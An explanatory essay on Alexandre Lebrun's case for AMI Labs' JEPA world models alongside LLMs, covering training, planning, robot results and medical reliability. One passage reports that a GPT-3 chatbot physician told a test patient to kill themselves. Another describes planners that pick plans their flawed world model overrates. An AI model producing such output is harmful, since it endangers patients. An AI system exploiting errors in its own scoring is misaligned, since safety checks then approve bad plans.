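# Alexandre Lebrun on world models versus large language models

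## Lebrun, AMI Labs and what they mean by a world model

Alexandre Lebrun, also known in print as Alex LeBrun, is chief executive of AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), an AI research company based in Paris. He argues that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, suit problems made of discrete symbols. He thinks hospitals, factories and robots instead need a system that learns from video and other sensor data to predict how a situation will change. AMI calls such a system a world model.

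Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner who founded and chairs AMI, goes further. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported from the RAISE summit in July that LeCun thinks LLMs are a dead end. Lebrun's wording has been milder. When his medical software company, Nabla (2025), announced a partnership with AMI, he said in the press release that world models "will complement today's LLMs". Steady progress in LLMs counts against LeCun's view, but Lebrun could still be right if some physical or clinical tasks go better with a world model alongside.

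### Career and interests

Lebrun has worked on language software for most of his career. A short biography published by the investor Aleph lists VirtuOz, an early maker of chatbots for businesses, and Wit.ai, a natural-language platform that Facebook bought in 2015. The speech-software company Nuance bought VirtuOz in 2012, according to Aleph, but the notice from Kroll, which advised on the sale, is dated 10 January 2013 (*VirtuOz Has Been Acquired by Nuance*). After the Wit.ai sale, Lebrun spent four years as head of engineering at FAIR, the AI research laboratory of Facebook (now Meta), where he worked alongside LeCun. He then co-founded Nabla, which sells AI scribe software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note.

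LeCun announced in late 2025 that he was leaving Meta. Fortune (2025) reported that within a month he was in talks to raise money for AMI and had named Lebrun its chief executive. The company formally launched on 10 March 2026. AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026) lists teams in Paris, New York, Montreal and Singapore and a funding round of $1.03 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) put the company's valuation at $3.5 billion before the new money. By September, AMI had not announced a product. Its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, told a conference that month that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

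Lebrun stayed at Nabla when he took the AMI job. Nabla (2026) lists him as executive chairman and chief AI officer, and the trade publication Healthcare Dive reported the same two roles in July. Under the companies' partnership, Nabla gets first access to AMI's models. LeCun was a founding investor in Nabla, and two venture firms, Cathay Innovation and HV Capital, have backed both companies. When Lebrun tells hospitals that LLMs have limits which world models could overcome, he is speaking as head of the supplier and chairman of its first customer in medicine. He also knows the weaknesses of language software from selling it for years. Neither his roles nor his experience settles whether he is right, but his own statements are weak evidence that world models work.

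### From the next token to the next state

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to each entry, and training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct token. The penalty is about 0.69 when p = 0.5 and about 4.6 when p = 0.01. To write, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. After this training, developers tune the network to follow instructions and solve problems, so a finished chatbot does much more than imitate its training text, though it still produces its output one token at a time.

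The fixed list makes uncertainty easy to handle. If five words could plausibly come next, the network can spread its probability over all five. There is no such list for camera images, because even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and nobody can list every image that might follow it. AMI Labs starts its case from this difference. On its website, the company describes real-world data as "continuous, high-dimensional, and noisy" and asserts that generative methods, which try to produce the future data itself, do not work well on it because so much of it is unpredictable.

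In its simplest form, a world model is a function that takes the current state of the world and an action and predicts the next state. The explainer *World Models* defines it this way and presents it as an extension of next-word prediction, with actions added. AMI uses the term more narrowly. Its models are meant to learn abstract representations of sensor data, which are lists of numbers that encode the data but leave out unpredictable detail. The models then predict future representations rather than pixels. A model that also takes a proposed action as input is called action-conditioned, and it lets a machine compare courses of action before trying one. In a statement quoted by the Singaporean development agency EDB, AMI said its systems would predict "how situations evolve, and how actions lead to consequences".

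Other companies use the term "world model" for an approach AMI considers wrong. World Labs, computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company, builds generative world models, which produce the future or unseen parts of a scene as images, video or 3D geometry. The company's *Atlas* (2026) introduces its latest model, which makes up to a minute of video from one or more still images while the user steers the camera. Like AMI, World Labs wants its models to help robots plan, so the two companies differ more in method than in purpose.

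In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik in 1943. He notes that control engineers have used models that compute the next state from the current state and an action since the 1950s. Those engineers usually wrote the equations by hand. LeCun proposed having a machine learn them, mostly by watching, as infants seem to learn that objects are permanent before they can do much to test it. His position paper reports no experiments, and he does not claim to have originated most of its ideas. Its main technical proposal is the design that AMI's description follows.

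### How JEPA learns

The design is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA ("embedding" is another word for a representation). Each training pair consists of *x*, what the sensors record now, and *y*, what they record a moment later. Training an action-conditioned model also uses *a*, the action taken in between. Each training step runs as follows.

1. An encoder E turns x into a representation, E(x).
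2. A second encoder E′ turns y into a representation, E′(y). This is the target.
3. A predictor P takes E(x) and the action a, and outputs an estimate of the target.
4. The training program measures the squared distance between estimate and target, and adjusts the networks to reduce it.

In one line, the quantity to reduce is

L = ‖ P(E(x), a) − E′(y) ‖²

If the estimate is (0.4, 1.1) and the target is (0.5, 0.9), then L = 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. The two encoders may differ, so x and y can be different kinds of data, such as video and sound, according to a set of reading notes on LeCun's proposal, *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022). When both are frames from the same camera, one encoder can process both. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, describes a small academic system that does this. Its encoder reduces each frame to 192 numbers,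 and the whole system has about 15 million adjustable parameters, few enough to train on a single graphics processor in a few hours. It isn't an AMI product, but it shows in full how a recent JEPA works.

A toy example shows why JEPA training can drop unpredictable detail. Suppose a camera films a cart rolling past a tree, and each frame can be described by two numbers. One is the cart's position, which follows exactly from the previous frame and the push on the cart. The other is the flicker of the leaves, which is +1 or −1 at random. A network that has to predict both numbers can do no better on the flicker than predict 0 every time, which gives a squared error of 1 on every frame. JEPA training instead compares representations, and the encoder that produces the target is also learning. An encoder that keeps the position and discards the flicker brings the error down to zero.

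This procedure sorts features by how predictable they are, not by how much they matter. A driver most needs to consider whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb, even though that may be impossible to tell from the current frame. LeCun treats this as a central problem in his paper. He calls for a world model that can produce several plausible futures, using an extra input (a latent variable) whose value selects the outcome. LeWorldModel's predictor has no such input and gives one next representation for each state and action. When several outcomes are possible, squared error pushes such a predictor towards their average, which may resemble none of them.

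Maes and colleagues also examined what their encoder had kept by training a separate network to turn the 192 numbers back into a picture. It recovered the general layout of the scene, but in predicted sequences finer details such as the angle of the robot's gripper came out imperfectly. In another test they altered the simulations and measured how far the next representation differed from the predicted one. Making an object jump to a random place raised this error significantly in all three environments. Changing an object's colour raised it less, and not significantly. Greater sensitivity to position than to colour suits a machine that pushes blocks, but would not suit one that has to read a warning light.

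### Collapse, and how to prevent it

The cart example also has a useless solution. If the encoder outputs the same number, say 7, for every frame and the predictor always outputs 7, the error is again exactly zero for any video, but the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. It can happen in JEPA because training the encoder also changes the targets, which is also why JEPA can leave out the flicker. Token predictors don't have this problem because their targets are fixed entries on a list that the network can't change.

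Earlier systems avoided the problem in several ways, each with a drawback. DINO-WM takes an encoder that other researchers had trained on about 124 million images and freezes it. Freezing prevents collapse but also stops the encoder from adapting to the task. Meta's V-JEPA video models make the target encoder a slow-moving average of the other encoder and block the training signal from passing through it. This works in practice, though theorists do not fully understand why. PLDM trains all its parts together using a loss with seven terms, and six of the settings that balance them need tuning.

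LeWorldModel replaces all this with a single extra penalty, called SIGReg, on top of the prediction error:

total loss = prediction error + λ × SIGReg

The penalty measures how far a batch of representations departs from a Gaussian cloud, meaning a bell curve that spreads equally in every direction. Testing this directly in 192 dimensions is hard, so SIGReg picks random directions (1,024 by default) and projects the representations onto each, which reduces every representation to one number per direction. It then uses a standard statistical test to check whether the numbers along each direction follow a bell curve, and averages the results. A theorem of Cramér and Wold justifies this method, since a distribution that matches the Gaussian along every direction must match it as a whole. An encoder that always outputs 7 produces a spike instead of a bell curve along every direction, so its penalty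 is large. The weight λ, normally 0.1, is the only setting that needs much tuning.

The two terms conflict because the prediction error falls when the encoder keeps less information, while SIGReg falls when the representations spread out. If the encoder in the cart example outputs one number, the best compromise is the position, the only feature that can vary from frame to frame without adding to the prediction error. If it outputs two, SIGReg penalises it unless both vary independently, and the easiest way to achieve that is to encode the flicker as well.

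Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel on four simulated tasks. It did better than both DINO-WM and PLDM at pushing a block to a target position and at moving a two-jointed arm, and slightly worse than DINO-WM at handling a cube in 3D. On the easiest task, moving between two rooms, it did worse than both. Maes and colleagues suggest that the model's representations of an environment with so little variety cannot easily fill a high-dimensional Gaussian. If they are right, the remedy for collapse relies on an assumption about how varied the world is, which suits some settings better than others.

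### Planning with a learned model

A trained world model can be used for planning, which means choosing a sequence of actions by predicting the results of several candidates and comparing them with a goal. In LeCun's 2022 scheme, an "actor" module proposes a sequence, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and a "cost" module scores them. The machine carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again.

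A case with a single number shows the steps. The state s starts at 0. The model has learned that an action a changes the state to

s′ = s + 0.9a

The goal is 2.7, and for safety the state must never exceed 3. The planner considers three candidates.

| Actions | Predicted states | Gap to goal at the end | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1.8, 2.7 | 0 | Accept |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 1.8 | 0.9 | Safe, but falls short |
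| 2, 2, −1 | 1.8, 3.6, 2.7 | 0 | Reject: passes 3 on the way |

LeWorldModel plans in much the same way, with 192 numbers instead of one. A user supplies a picture of the desired outcome, and the encoder converts it into a goal representation. The planner samples many action sequences, predicts where each one ends, keeps those that end nearest the goal, samples new ones close to them, and repeats. Full planning takes less than a second and is up to 48 times faster than with DINO-WM.

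The third row of the table shows that safety in such a system comes from a limit added to the world model. LeWorldModel scores a sequence only by the distance between its final predicted state and the goal, so (2, 2, −1) scores the same as (1, 1, 1). The limit of 3 rules it out, and somebody had to write that limit down and apply it to every intermediate state. AMI's website says that its systems will plan "subject to safety guardrails", and LeCun's paper has a place for these in the cost module, part of which engineers fix in advance and training cannot change. In both cases, the world model supplies only the predictions that the guardrail checks.

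Checking them is also harder than the table suggests. In the table, the state is a number with a plain meaning, so "no more than 3" is easy to state. The 192 numbers in a learned representation are unlabeled. To limit, say, the angle of a block, an engineer needs a second model that estimates the angle from the representation. Maes and colleagues trained such models, called probes, for their block-pushing task. The correlation between the true angle and the estimate was 0.902 for a linear probe and 0.990 for a more flexible one. That is good evidence that the representation contains the physics of the task, but a guardrail would still have to rely on an estimate with some error.

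The predictions may also be wrong. Suppose each unit of action actually moves the state by 1.2, not 0.9. The approved plan (1, 1, 1) then takes the state to 1.2, 2.4 and 3.6, breaking the limit that the planner had checked. Replanning helps. After the first action, the machine observes 1.2 instead of the predicted 0.9. By its model, the remaining 1.5 takes two equal actions of about 0.83. The first brings the state to 2.2, and the machine replans and finishes at about 2.87, past the goal but within the limit. The model is still wrong, but frequent observation has kept the error small. Replanning works when mistakes show up quickly and the machine can correct them, but it is much less useful where a single action does irreversible harm.

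Long plans are harder for a related reason. Each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction, so errors accumulate. Maes and colleagues acknowledge that their system plans only over short horizons. It also needs recordings that cover enough of what can happen and that include the actions taken, which ordinary video lacks. In 2022, LeCun proposed handling long plans with a hierarchy, in which a coarse model plans over long periods and finer models fill in the steps. Four years later, *LeWorldModel* still lists hierarchical models as future work.

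## Why Lebrun says predicting tokens is not enough

Building such a planner makes sense only if language models can't already do its job. Lebrun argues from five premises that they can't.

1. Predicting tokens works best on discrete, low-dimensional tasks, meaning those that a modest string of symbols can describe. Lebrun made this point on LinkedIn in March 2026, and he counted coding and mathematics among such tasks.
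2. Reality is continuous, noisy and high-dimensional. AMI Labs bases its technical case on this, and Lebrun drew the same contrast in a talk for the start-up accelerator Y Combinator.
3. Text is a second-hand account of the world, so a system that learns from it lacks common sense in new situations. This also comes from the Y Combinator talk.
4. Acting well requires predicting the consequences of actions. AMI's website offers world models as a way to do this, and LeCun calls it a requirement. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, quotes him asking how anyone could otherwise make sure that a system acts safely or finishes its task.
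5. Robot controllers built on language models are poor substitutes. In the talk, Lebrun dismissed vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements, as slow, inaccurate and too expensive to run continuously.

The account of the talk comes from Summify's *What Big Tech Missed And How Startups Can Still Win*, a machine-written summary, so it is useful for following Lebrun's argument but not for quoting him.

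### Coexistence and LeCun's larger claim

Lebrun concludes that LLMs and world models will coexist. According to Summify, he expects LLMs to remain better at language, mathematics and programming, and world models to do better on noisy problems that unfold over a long time.

Asked whether today's models will lead to human-level intelligence, LeCun answered "Absolutely no," according to Gamble's *AI for the Real World*. The essay identifies AMI as a portfolio company of the investor Zetta, so it isn't a neutral source. Brown University (2026) quotes LeCun calling the industry's bet on reaching human-level intelligence this way "complete BS". Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a May 2025 interview in which he was a little more careful. He ruled out reaching human level "by just scaling up LLMs", which leaves open whether an LLM with something added could.

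In the Y Combinator talk, Lebrun also welcomed growing agreement that LLMs alone won't produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). But he doesn't describe AMI's work with terms such as AGI because he sees no useful definition of them, according to a summary of a July interview, Performance Golf's *AMI Labs CEO Alexandre LeBrun avoids terms like AGI and superintelligence* (2026). His case for AMI doesn't depend on LeCun's claim.

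### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

AI's mathematical results of 2026 fit Lebrun's concession about mathematics. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science (2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, though the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit. In December, Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, as the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

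Neither subject is discrete or low-dimensional. Fluids are continuous, and the spaces in the second problem have infinitely many dimensions. Only the proofs are discrete, since each is a finite string of symbols that a program can check step by step. So Lebrun's first premise must be about the form in which the machine receives a problem, not the problem's subject. This narrows his claim, because engineers and doctors also express much of what they know about turbines and patients in symbols.

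LeCun makes the same exception for coding and mathematics. He told Gamble that in these fields manipulating symbols is "kind of the substrate of reasoning". But he also said that LLMs cannot search for an answer and "just produce an answer, a token". Thousands of agents working for 88 hours on one problem are searching for an answer. He could reply that the search happens in the software around the network, which is a fair point about a single pass through a single model but doesn't support a general claim that LLMs cannot reason. His explanation in Seoul doesn't support that claim either. By Nam's account, he put coding and mathematics among the tasks with predictable sequences, but a proof that specialists had failed to find for decades is not predictable in any ordinary sense.

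A rival explanation for the success in these two fields is that computers can check the work. A developer can run a program or a proof checker millions of times and train the model on whatever passes. If checking matters more than discreteness, LLMs should also improve at physical tasks wherever a simulator can score the attempts.

### Which predictions the noise spoils

Hebert, a roboticist outside AMI who has worked in the field for more than four decades, agrees that the physical world is harder than text. In Fortune (2026), he said that picking up a cup involves the geometry of the world, the movement of the hand and the contact with the cup, and called this "much more complex than just predicting the next word".

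LeCun's own example is a pen balanced on a hand. Anyone can predict that the pen will fall when the hand lets go, but not which way. He told Gamble that he had failed for about ten years because he was trying to predict video pixel by pixel.

That is a good argument against producing future frames, but a much weaker one against a VLA. A VLA takes images as input and doesn't have to predict the next one. It outputs a movement, which can be specified in a few numbers. In the robot-arm tests of *Slot-JEPA* (2026), an action is seven numbers, six for the position and angle of the hand and one for the opening of the gripper. A controller that learns to output those numbers can ignore rustling leaves as easily as a JEPA can, since its training doesn't reward it for predicting them. So the noise of the world doesn't by itself show that language-based controllers must fail.

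### Do LLMs already contain world models?

Lebrun compares an LLM to a well-read person who has never experienced the world. LeCun estimates how much data a young child receives through sight. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. In that time, two optic nerves with a million fibres each, carrying one byte per second per fibre, would have delivered about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes. LeCun told Gamble that this is roughly as much as all the text used to train a modern LLM.

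The calculation measures data rather than knowledge. A child sees nearly the same thing from one second to the next, whereas text is condensed. A sentence can convey that dropped glasses break without anyone having to drop one. It is harder to determine whether a network trained on such sentences builds a usable model of the things they describe.

Researchers have tried to answer it by looking inside the networks. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented words that could end it, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line with a different ending. A system that outputs one token at a time can therefore still prepare for tokens well ahead, although a line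 of verse is very different from a physical scene.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for Lebrun's view in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network of the same general type as an LLM on the orbits of planets. It predicted the orbits well, but when they adapted it to related physics tasks, it failed to apply Newton's laws and behaved as if it had learned separate rules of thumb. Lebrun warns about this kind of shallow knowledge. But the network had learned from the positions of planets, not from text, so second-hand data can't be the cause. A network can predict well without finding the underlying laws, and a JEPA could have the same problem.

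Developers have also stopped training on text alone. Since the first version in 2023, Google has trained its Gemini models on images, audio and video as well as text. That weakens the third premise considerably, because the training data now includes video of glasses breaking. Ordinary video still doesn't record actions, but JEPA systems that learn from it lack that information too.

The need to predict consequences has some theoretical support. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals over many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, which an observer could in principle extract from its choices. This supports the fourth premise but undercuts the inference that a separate world model is needed. If a controller built on an LLM became general enough, it would have acquired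 a world model during training, whether or not its developers had planned one. Evidence from robots is needed to determine which kind of training produces such an agent sooner or more efficiently, because the theorem doesn't address that.

### What JEPA robots can do

The abstract of Meta's June 2025 paper on V-JEPA 2, reprinted by Language Log, describes training in two stages. The network first learned from more than a million hours of internet video, without any record of actions. The researchers then trained an action-conditioned version, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. They ran it on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the data, and used pictures to specify its goals.

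In the full paper, *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) reported that the arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%. To help the system, the researchers also gave it pictures of the intermediate stages. It needed about 16 seconds to plan each action, so Lebrun's complaint that VLAs are slow applied at least as well to this world model. LeWorldModel plans far faster, but on much simpler simulated tasks.

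Without the intermediate pictures, the same method failed completely. To put a cup on the far side of a table, the arm first has to reach for the cup, which may take it away from where the cup should end up. A planner that scores each short sequence by its closeness to the final picture rejects such a move because it worsens the score. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), from researchers at Meta and several universities, addresses this with two world models. A coarse model predicts a few widely spaced states on the way to the goal. A finer model then takes the first of these states as its target and works out the movements. The paper compares this system with the single-level planner and with three VLAs on a real arm.

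| Controller | Form of the goal | Cup | Box | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC, one level | Picture | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, two levels | Picture | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| π0.5-DROID (VLA) | Words | 68% | 36% | – |
| π0-FAST-DROID (VLA) | Words | 52% | 18% | – |
| Octo (VLA) | Picture | 0% | 0% | 43% |

This is the most direct comparison between the two approaches, and it favours world models slightly. The gap between the two-level planner and the best VLA is one success in 50 trials with the cup and 12 with the box. The world models learned from about 130 hours of robot recordings, roughly 1/77 of the VLAs' training data, which matters where recordings are expensive. But a picture of the finished state contains exact positions that a written instruction leaves out. The 50 trials also repeat ten arrangements five times each, with much the same result every time, so they are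 closer to ten independent tests. The trials don't test how the systems cope with people walking past or with hours of continuous work.

AMI's researchers have taken the idea further. In *H-JEPA* (2026), by Zhang, Terver and colleagues, each level predicts in its own representation, and higher levels are more abstract and predict further ahead. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) notes that all five authors, including LeCun, list AMI as their affiliation. With three levels, success at steering a simulated four-legged robot through a maze rose from 18% to 73%. *Slot-JEPA* instead organises the representation around objects. It succeeded in 86.1% of 108 robot-arm cases, against 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of Meta's model. The gap was widest at placing objects (76.7% against zero), but Slot-JEPA again received a picture for each stage of a task.

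The largest study asks whether bigger world models are better ones. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors of between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 types of robot, with 6,692 hours of recorded actions. French Tech Journal treats this as AMI's work, but the paper lists Meta's FAIR laboratory and academic institutions in Montreal. Prediction error L falls with the amount of computing C used in training according to

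L(C) = A · C^(α − γ ln C) + E

Here E is the error that no amount of computing removes, and A, α and γ are constants fitted to the data. Taking logarithms gives

ln(L − E) = ln A + α ln C − γ (ln C)²

With the squared term, the benefit of each tenfold increase in computing changes with scale, whereas under an ordinary power law it would stay constant. The researchers used the formula to forecast the error of models larger than those they had used to fit it.

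Lower error also went with better behaviour. On the real arm, models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object. These results are encouraging for AMI's method, since LLM developers have relied on the same kind of predictability to justify large investments. But they fit less well with Lebrun's expectation, as Summify reports it, that world models will be cheaper to run because they may need fewer parameters. The larger predictors did better here, and a planner has to run its predictor many times for each action. Zholus and colleagues also kept the predictor deterministic, like LeWorldModel's.

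### What robots running language-based models can do

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics line began in 2025 with a vision-language-action model built on Gemini. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reports a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines, succeeding 96% of the time. Lebrun thinks LLM technology falls short in factories, among other places, so this result is strong evidence against dismissing language-based controllers as poor substitutes.

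Lebrun would presumably reply that a production line is orderly. In the Y Combinator talk, he complained about robots in open environments such as homes and streets, where they encounter things their developers never showed them. The 96% figure covers one kind of job and doesn't measure how well robots handle such surprises. It also can't show that a JEPA would have done worse, because no JEPA attempted the same task.

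General-purpose models have started to control robots as well. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. With so few episodes, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 71%. A simulation also can't establish how a controller would handle worn joints, slippery objects or a dirty camera lens. Still, a model used mainly for writing and coding should not succeed this often if training on tokens taught it nothing about acting in space. LeCun told Gamble that LLMs are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. That is hard to reconcile with 61 successes, unless the tasks needed no such prediction.

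LeCun's comparison with people holds up better against these results. In October, as Nam reported, he pointed out that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can do without training. That fairly describes how far robotics has to go, but JEPA robots are no closer to matching a 10-year-old than VLAs are.

### Garrido's proposal to combine them

At a conference in Seoul on 14 October, Quentin Garrido, a research scientist at AMI, proposed combining VLAs with world models, according to Kim (2026) in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*, a report for ZDNet Korea. The VLA would quickly suggest several actions, and the world model would predict the result of each so that the robot could choose the best. Kim likens the VLA to intuition and the world model to deliberate thought.

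The division of labour makes technical sense because a planner like LeWorldModel's starts from random action sequences, most of them useless, and a VLA could start it from sensible ones. The world model could then detect suggestions that would knock something over. The scheme's weakness is that the robot can choose only among the actions the VLA offers. Garrido also acknowledged that long tasks remain hard, and suggested hierarchical planning and parallel computing to help. He said putting predictions to practical use now matters more than making them slightly better.

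His proposal is hard to reconcile with Lebrun's verdict on VLAs, because it relies on them for speed, which Lebrun thinks they lack. It fits much better with Lebrun's prediction of coexistence.

*VLA-JEPA* (2026) describes an early hybrid that combines the two during training instead. This VLA learns from videos of people and with the help of a latent world model. In ten real trials at picking up a banana, it and π0.5 both succeeded about half the time. Its developers also asked the robots to place an object on the top shelf, which the training data had not included. All the models failed, with or without a world model, although the developers saw signs that theirs generalised better. Lebrun blames failures in new situations on learning from text, but this failure also affected a system that had learned from video.

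## The claim that world models would be more reliable, especially in medicine

Lebrun's most specific claims about reliability concern medicine, where a controller that fails in a new situation can injure a patient. In an interview with Amy Feldman of Forbes, published on 21 January 2026, he said that LLMs suit scribing, information retrieval and some clinical support. He called these "just 1% or 5% of the problems" and said LLMs are too inaccurate for other clinical uses or for autonomous agents.

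"Being wrong 1% of the time is not possible in healthcare," Lebrun said while still running Nabla, according to Pear Healthcare Playbook's *Lessons from Alexandre Lebrun, CEO and Co-Founder of Nabla*. Nabla had tried using GPT-3 as a chatbot physician. It seemed credible at first, but after five minutes it told a test patient to kill themselves. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the episode explains his caution better than it describes current systems.

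When Nabla announced its partnership with AMI in December 2025, it listed hallucinations, "non-deterministic reasoning" and limited handling of continuous data as constraints of LLMs. It said AMI's technology would put it in a position to offer the first medical agents that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could certify. *AMI Raises $1.03B to Build World Models* (Groll, Raison and Lebrun, 2026) promised "safe, deterministic, auditable decision-making" with "strong human oversight".

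Lebrun and LeCun also made their case at Nabla's own conference, where the emergency physician Graham Walker interviewed them for his podcast, *How I Doctor*. Offcall's *What Is a World Model?* describes their aim there as AI that supports clinical judgement without replacing it, which is more modest than the autonomous systems in the press release. LeCun himself is harsher about LLMs than either company, and the description of a May 2026 podcast, *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*, includes his view that they are "intrinsically unsafe".

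### Accuracy, repeatability, audit and safety limits

These statements treat four different properties as one: giving true answers, giving the same answer each time, being open to audit, and staying within safety limits. A system can have any one of them without the others. For instance, software that recommends the same wrong dose every time is consistent but inaccurate.

A JEPA doesn't write text, so it can't invent a symptom or a reference, but it can still predict a recovery that never happens. Doctors would also need its output in words, and an LLM that supplied them could hallucinate. Asgari and colleagues, in npj Digital Medicine in 2025, had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from LLM-written consultation notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. If errors were independent, a 20-sentence note would have about a 26% chance of containing at least one. People can check a note against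 the recording, but that error rate fails Lebrun's standard unless a clinician corrects the note before signing it.

Repeatability is a weaker argument for world models. Lebrun told Pear Healthcare Playbook that generative AI is "technically deterministic" but not in practice, which is fair. A developer can make an LLM always pick the most probable token, but small rounding differences on shared servers may still change the result, and preventing them takes extra engineering. LeWorldModel's predictor is also deterministic, but its planner starts from random action sequences, so two runs can produce different plans unless the developer makes both use the same random numbers.

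Clinical world models are often designed to produce probabilities. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) defines its model of sepsis patients as a probability distribution over the next state and outcome. This is sensible because two patients with similar records can respond differently to the same drug. This world model therefore also fits the description "systems based on probability", which Groll and colleagues use as a criticism of LLMs.

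To support audits, a planner could record the patient's estimated state, each treatment it considered, and the predicted result and score of each. An auditor might then see that the planner rejected a larger dose because it predicted a dangerous fall in blood pressure. That would be a real gain, although the auditor would need probes to interpret the unlabelled numbers in the representation. An LLM system can already log the documents it retrieved, the tools it called and its written reasoning, but that reasoning may omit what determined the answer.

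Hospital software can also enforce some safety limits without a world model, for example by rejecting any order above a maximum dose, whether a doctor or an LLM wrote it. A world model could add a check on the order's predicted effects, such as the patient's blood pressure six hours later. This check is probably the most useful item on Nabla's list, but it works only if the prediction is accurate enough.

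### Do errors compound?

LeCun has argued that producing text one token at a time makes an LLM increasingly likely to go wrong. In an older interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he said that each token carries some chance of taking the output outside the set of reasonable answers. If that chance is e at every step, and errors are independent and never corrected, the probability that n steps are all right is

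P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each step has a 1% chance of error and errors are independent, a sequence of 100 steps is entirely correct about 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption".

The assumption that nobody corrects the errors is just as strong. LLM systems can test a program, read the error message and rewrite the faulty line. If a system catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the effective error rate falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and the chance of getting 100 steps right rises from 37% to about 90%. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 show that very long chains of reasoning can succeed when a system has a reliable way to find its mistakes.

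Medicine has fewer such checks. A scribe's note can be compared with a recording, but an error in a treatment decision may not become apparent until days later, and a second LLM asked to review the decision may make the same mistake as the first. So the reply to LeCun is stronger for documentation than for treatment.

His more relevant point in the same interview is that developers can train an LLM on common questions, but these are a tiny part of all possible prompts, and he expects nonsense outside them. Patients with rare combinations of illnesses pose this problem for any learned system. World models face it too, because a planner chooses the actions that score best, however unusual they are. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that this can push a world model into states that were rare or absent in training, where its errors are large.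 These add to the small errors that build up over any long plan.

### When a safety check approves a bad plan

In the earlier planning example, an approved plan broke the limit of 3 because each action moved the state by 1.2a instead of the predicted 0.9a. An engineer could guard against this with a safety margin, but would have to know how wrong the model can be. If real effects may be up to a third larger than predicted, the limit on predicted states has to fall from 3 to 2.25, because 2.25 × 1.2 / 0.9 = 3. This keeps the machine safe, but if the original model was right, the machine stops at 2.25 and never reaches its goal of 2.7.

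Planning can make a world model's errors worse by selecting the plans about which the model is most wrong. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested this in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* on published world models, including DINO-WM and LeWorldModel. Their standard planner sampled 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 in all. A sequence can score well because it is good or because the model overestimates it. If the model wrongly gave a high score to one sequence in a thousand, 9,000 random samples would contain about nine such sequences.

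DINO-WM's plans for moving through a door between two rooms succeeded in 56% of cases after 11 rounds but only 39% after 30, even though the predicted results kept improving. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had already solved, and the other six lost at most 8%.

These failures are difficult to detect from the predictions alone. Tian and colleagues tried several scores for separating good plans from bad ones. None based on the model's predictions exceeded 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor reading the predicted outcome of a failed plan would therefore often see a convincing success. Limiting actions to the range seen in training didn't solve the problem either, because the model mispredicted the outcomes of some bad plans that combined ordinary actions.

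A useful repair adds a small network that estimates the actions that would produce the predicted states, and the planner penalises any plan whose actions don't match. On the two-room task, this raised success after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%, with at most 3.1% more planning time, though 24% of plans still failed. In a test with LeWorldModel, where the robot replanned as it went, the repair raised success at moving a cube from 70% to 81%.

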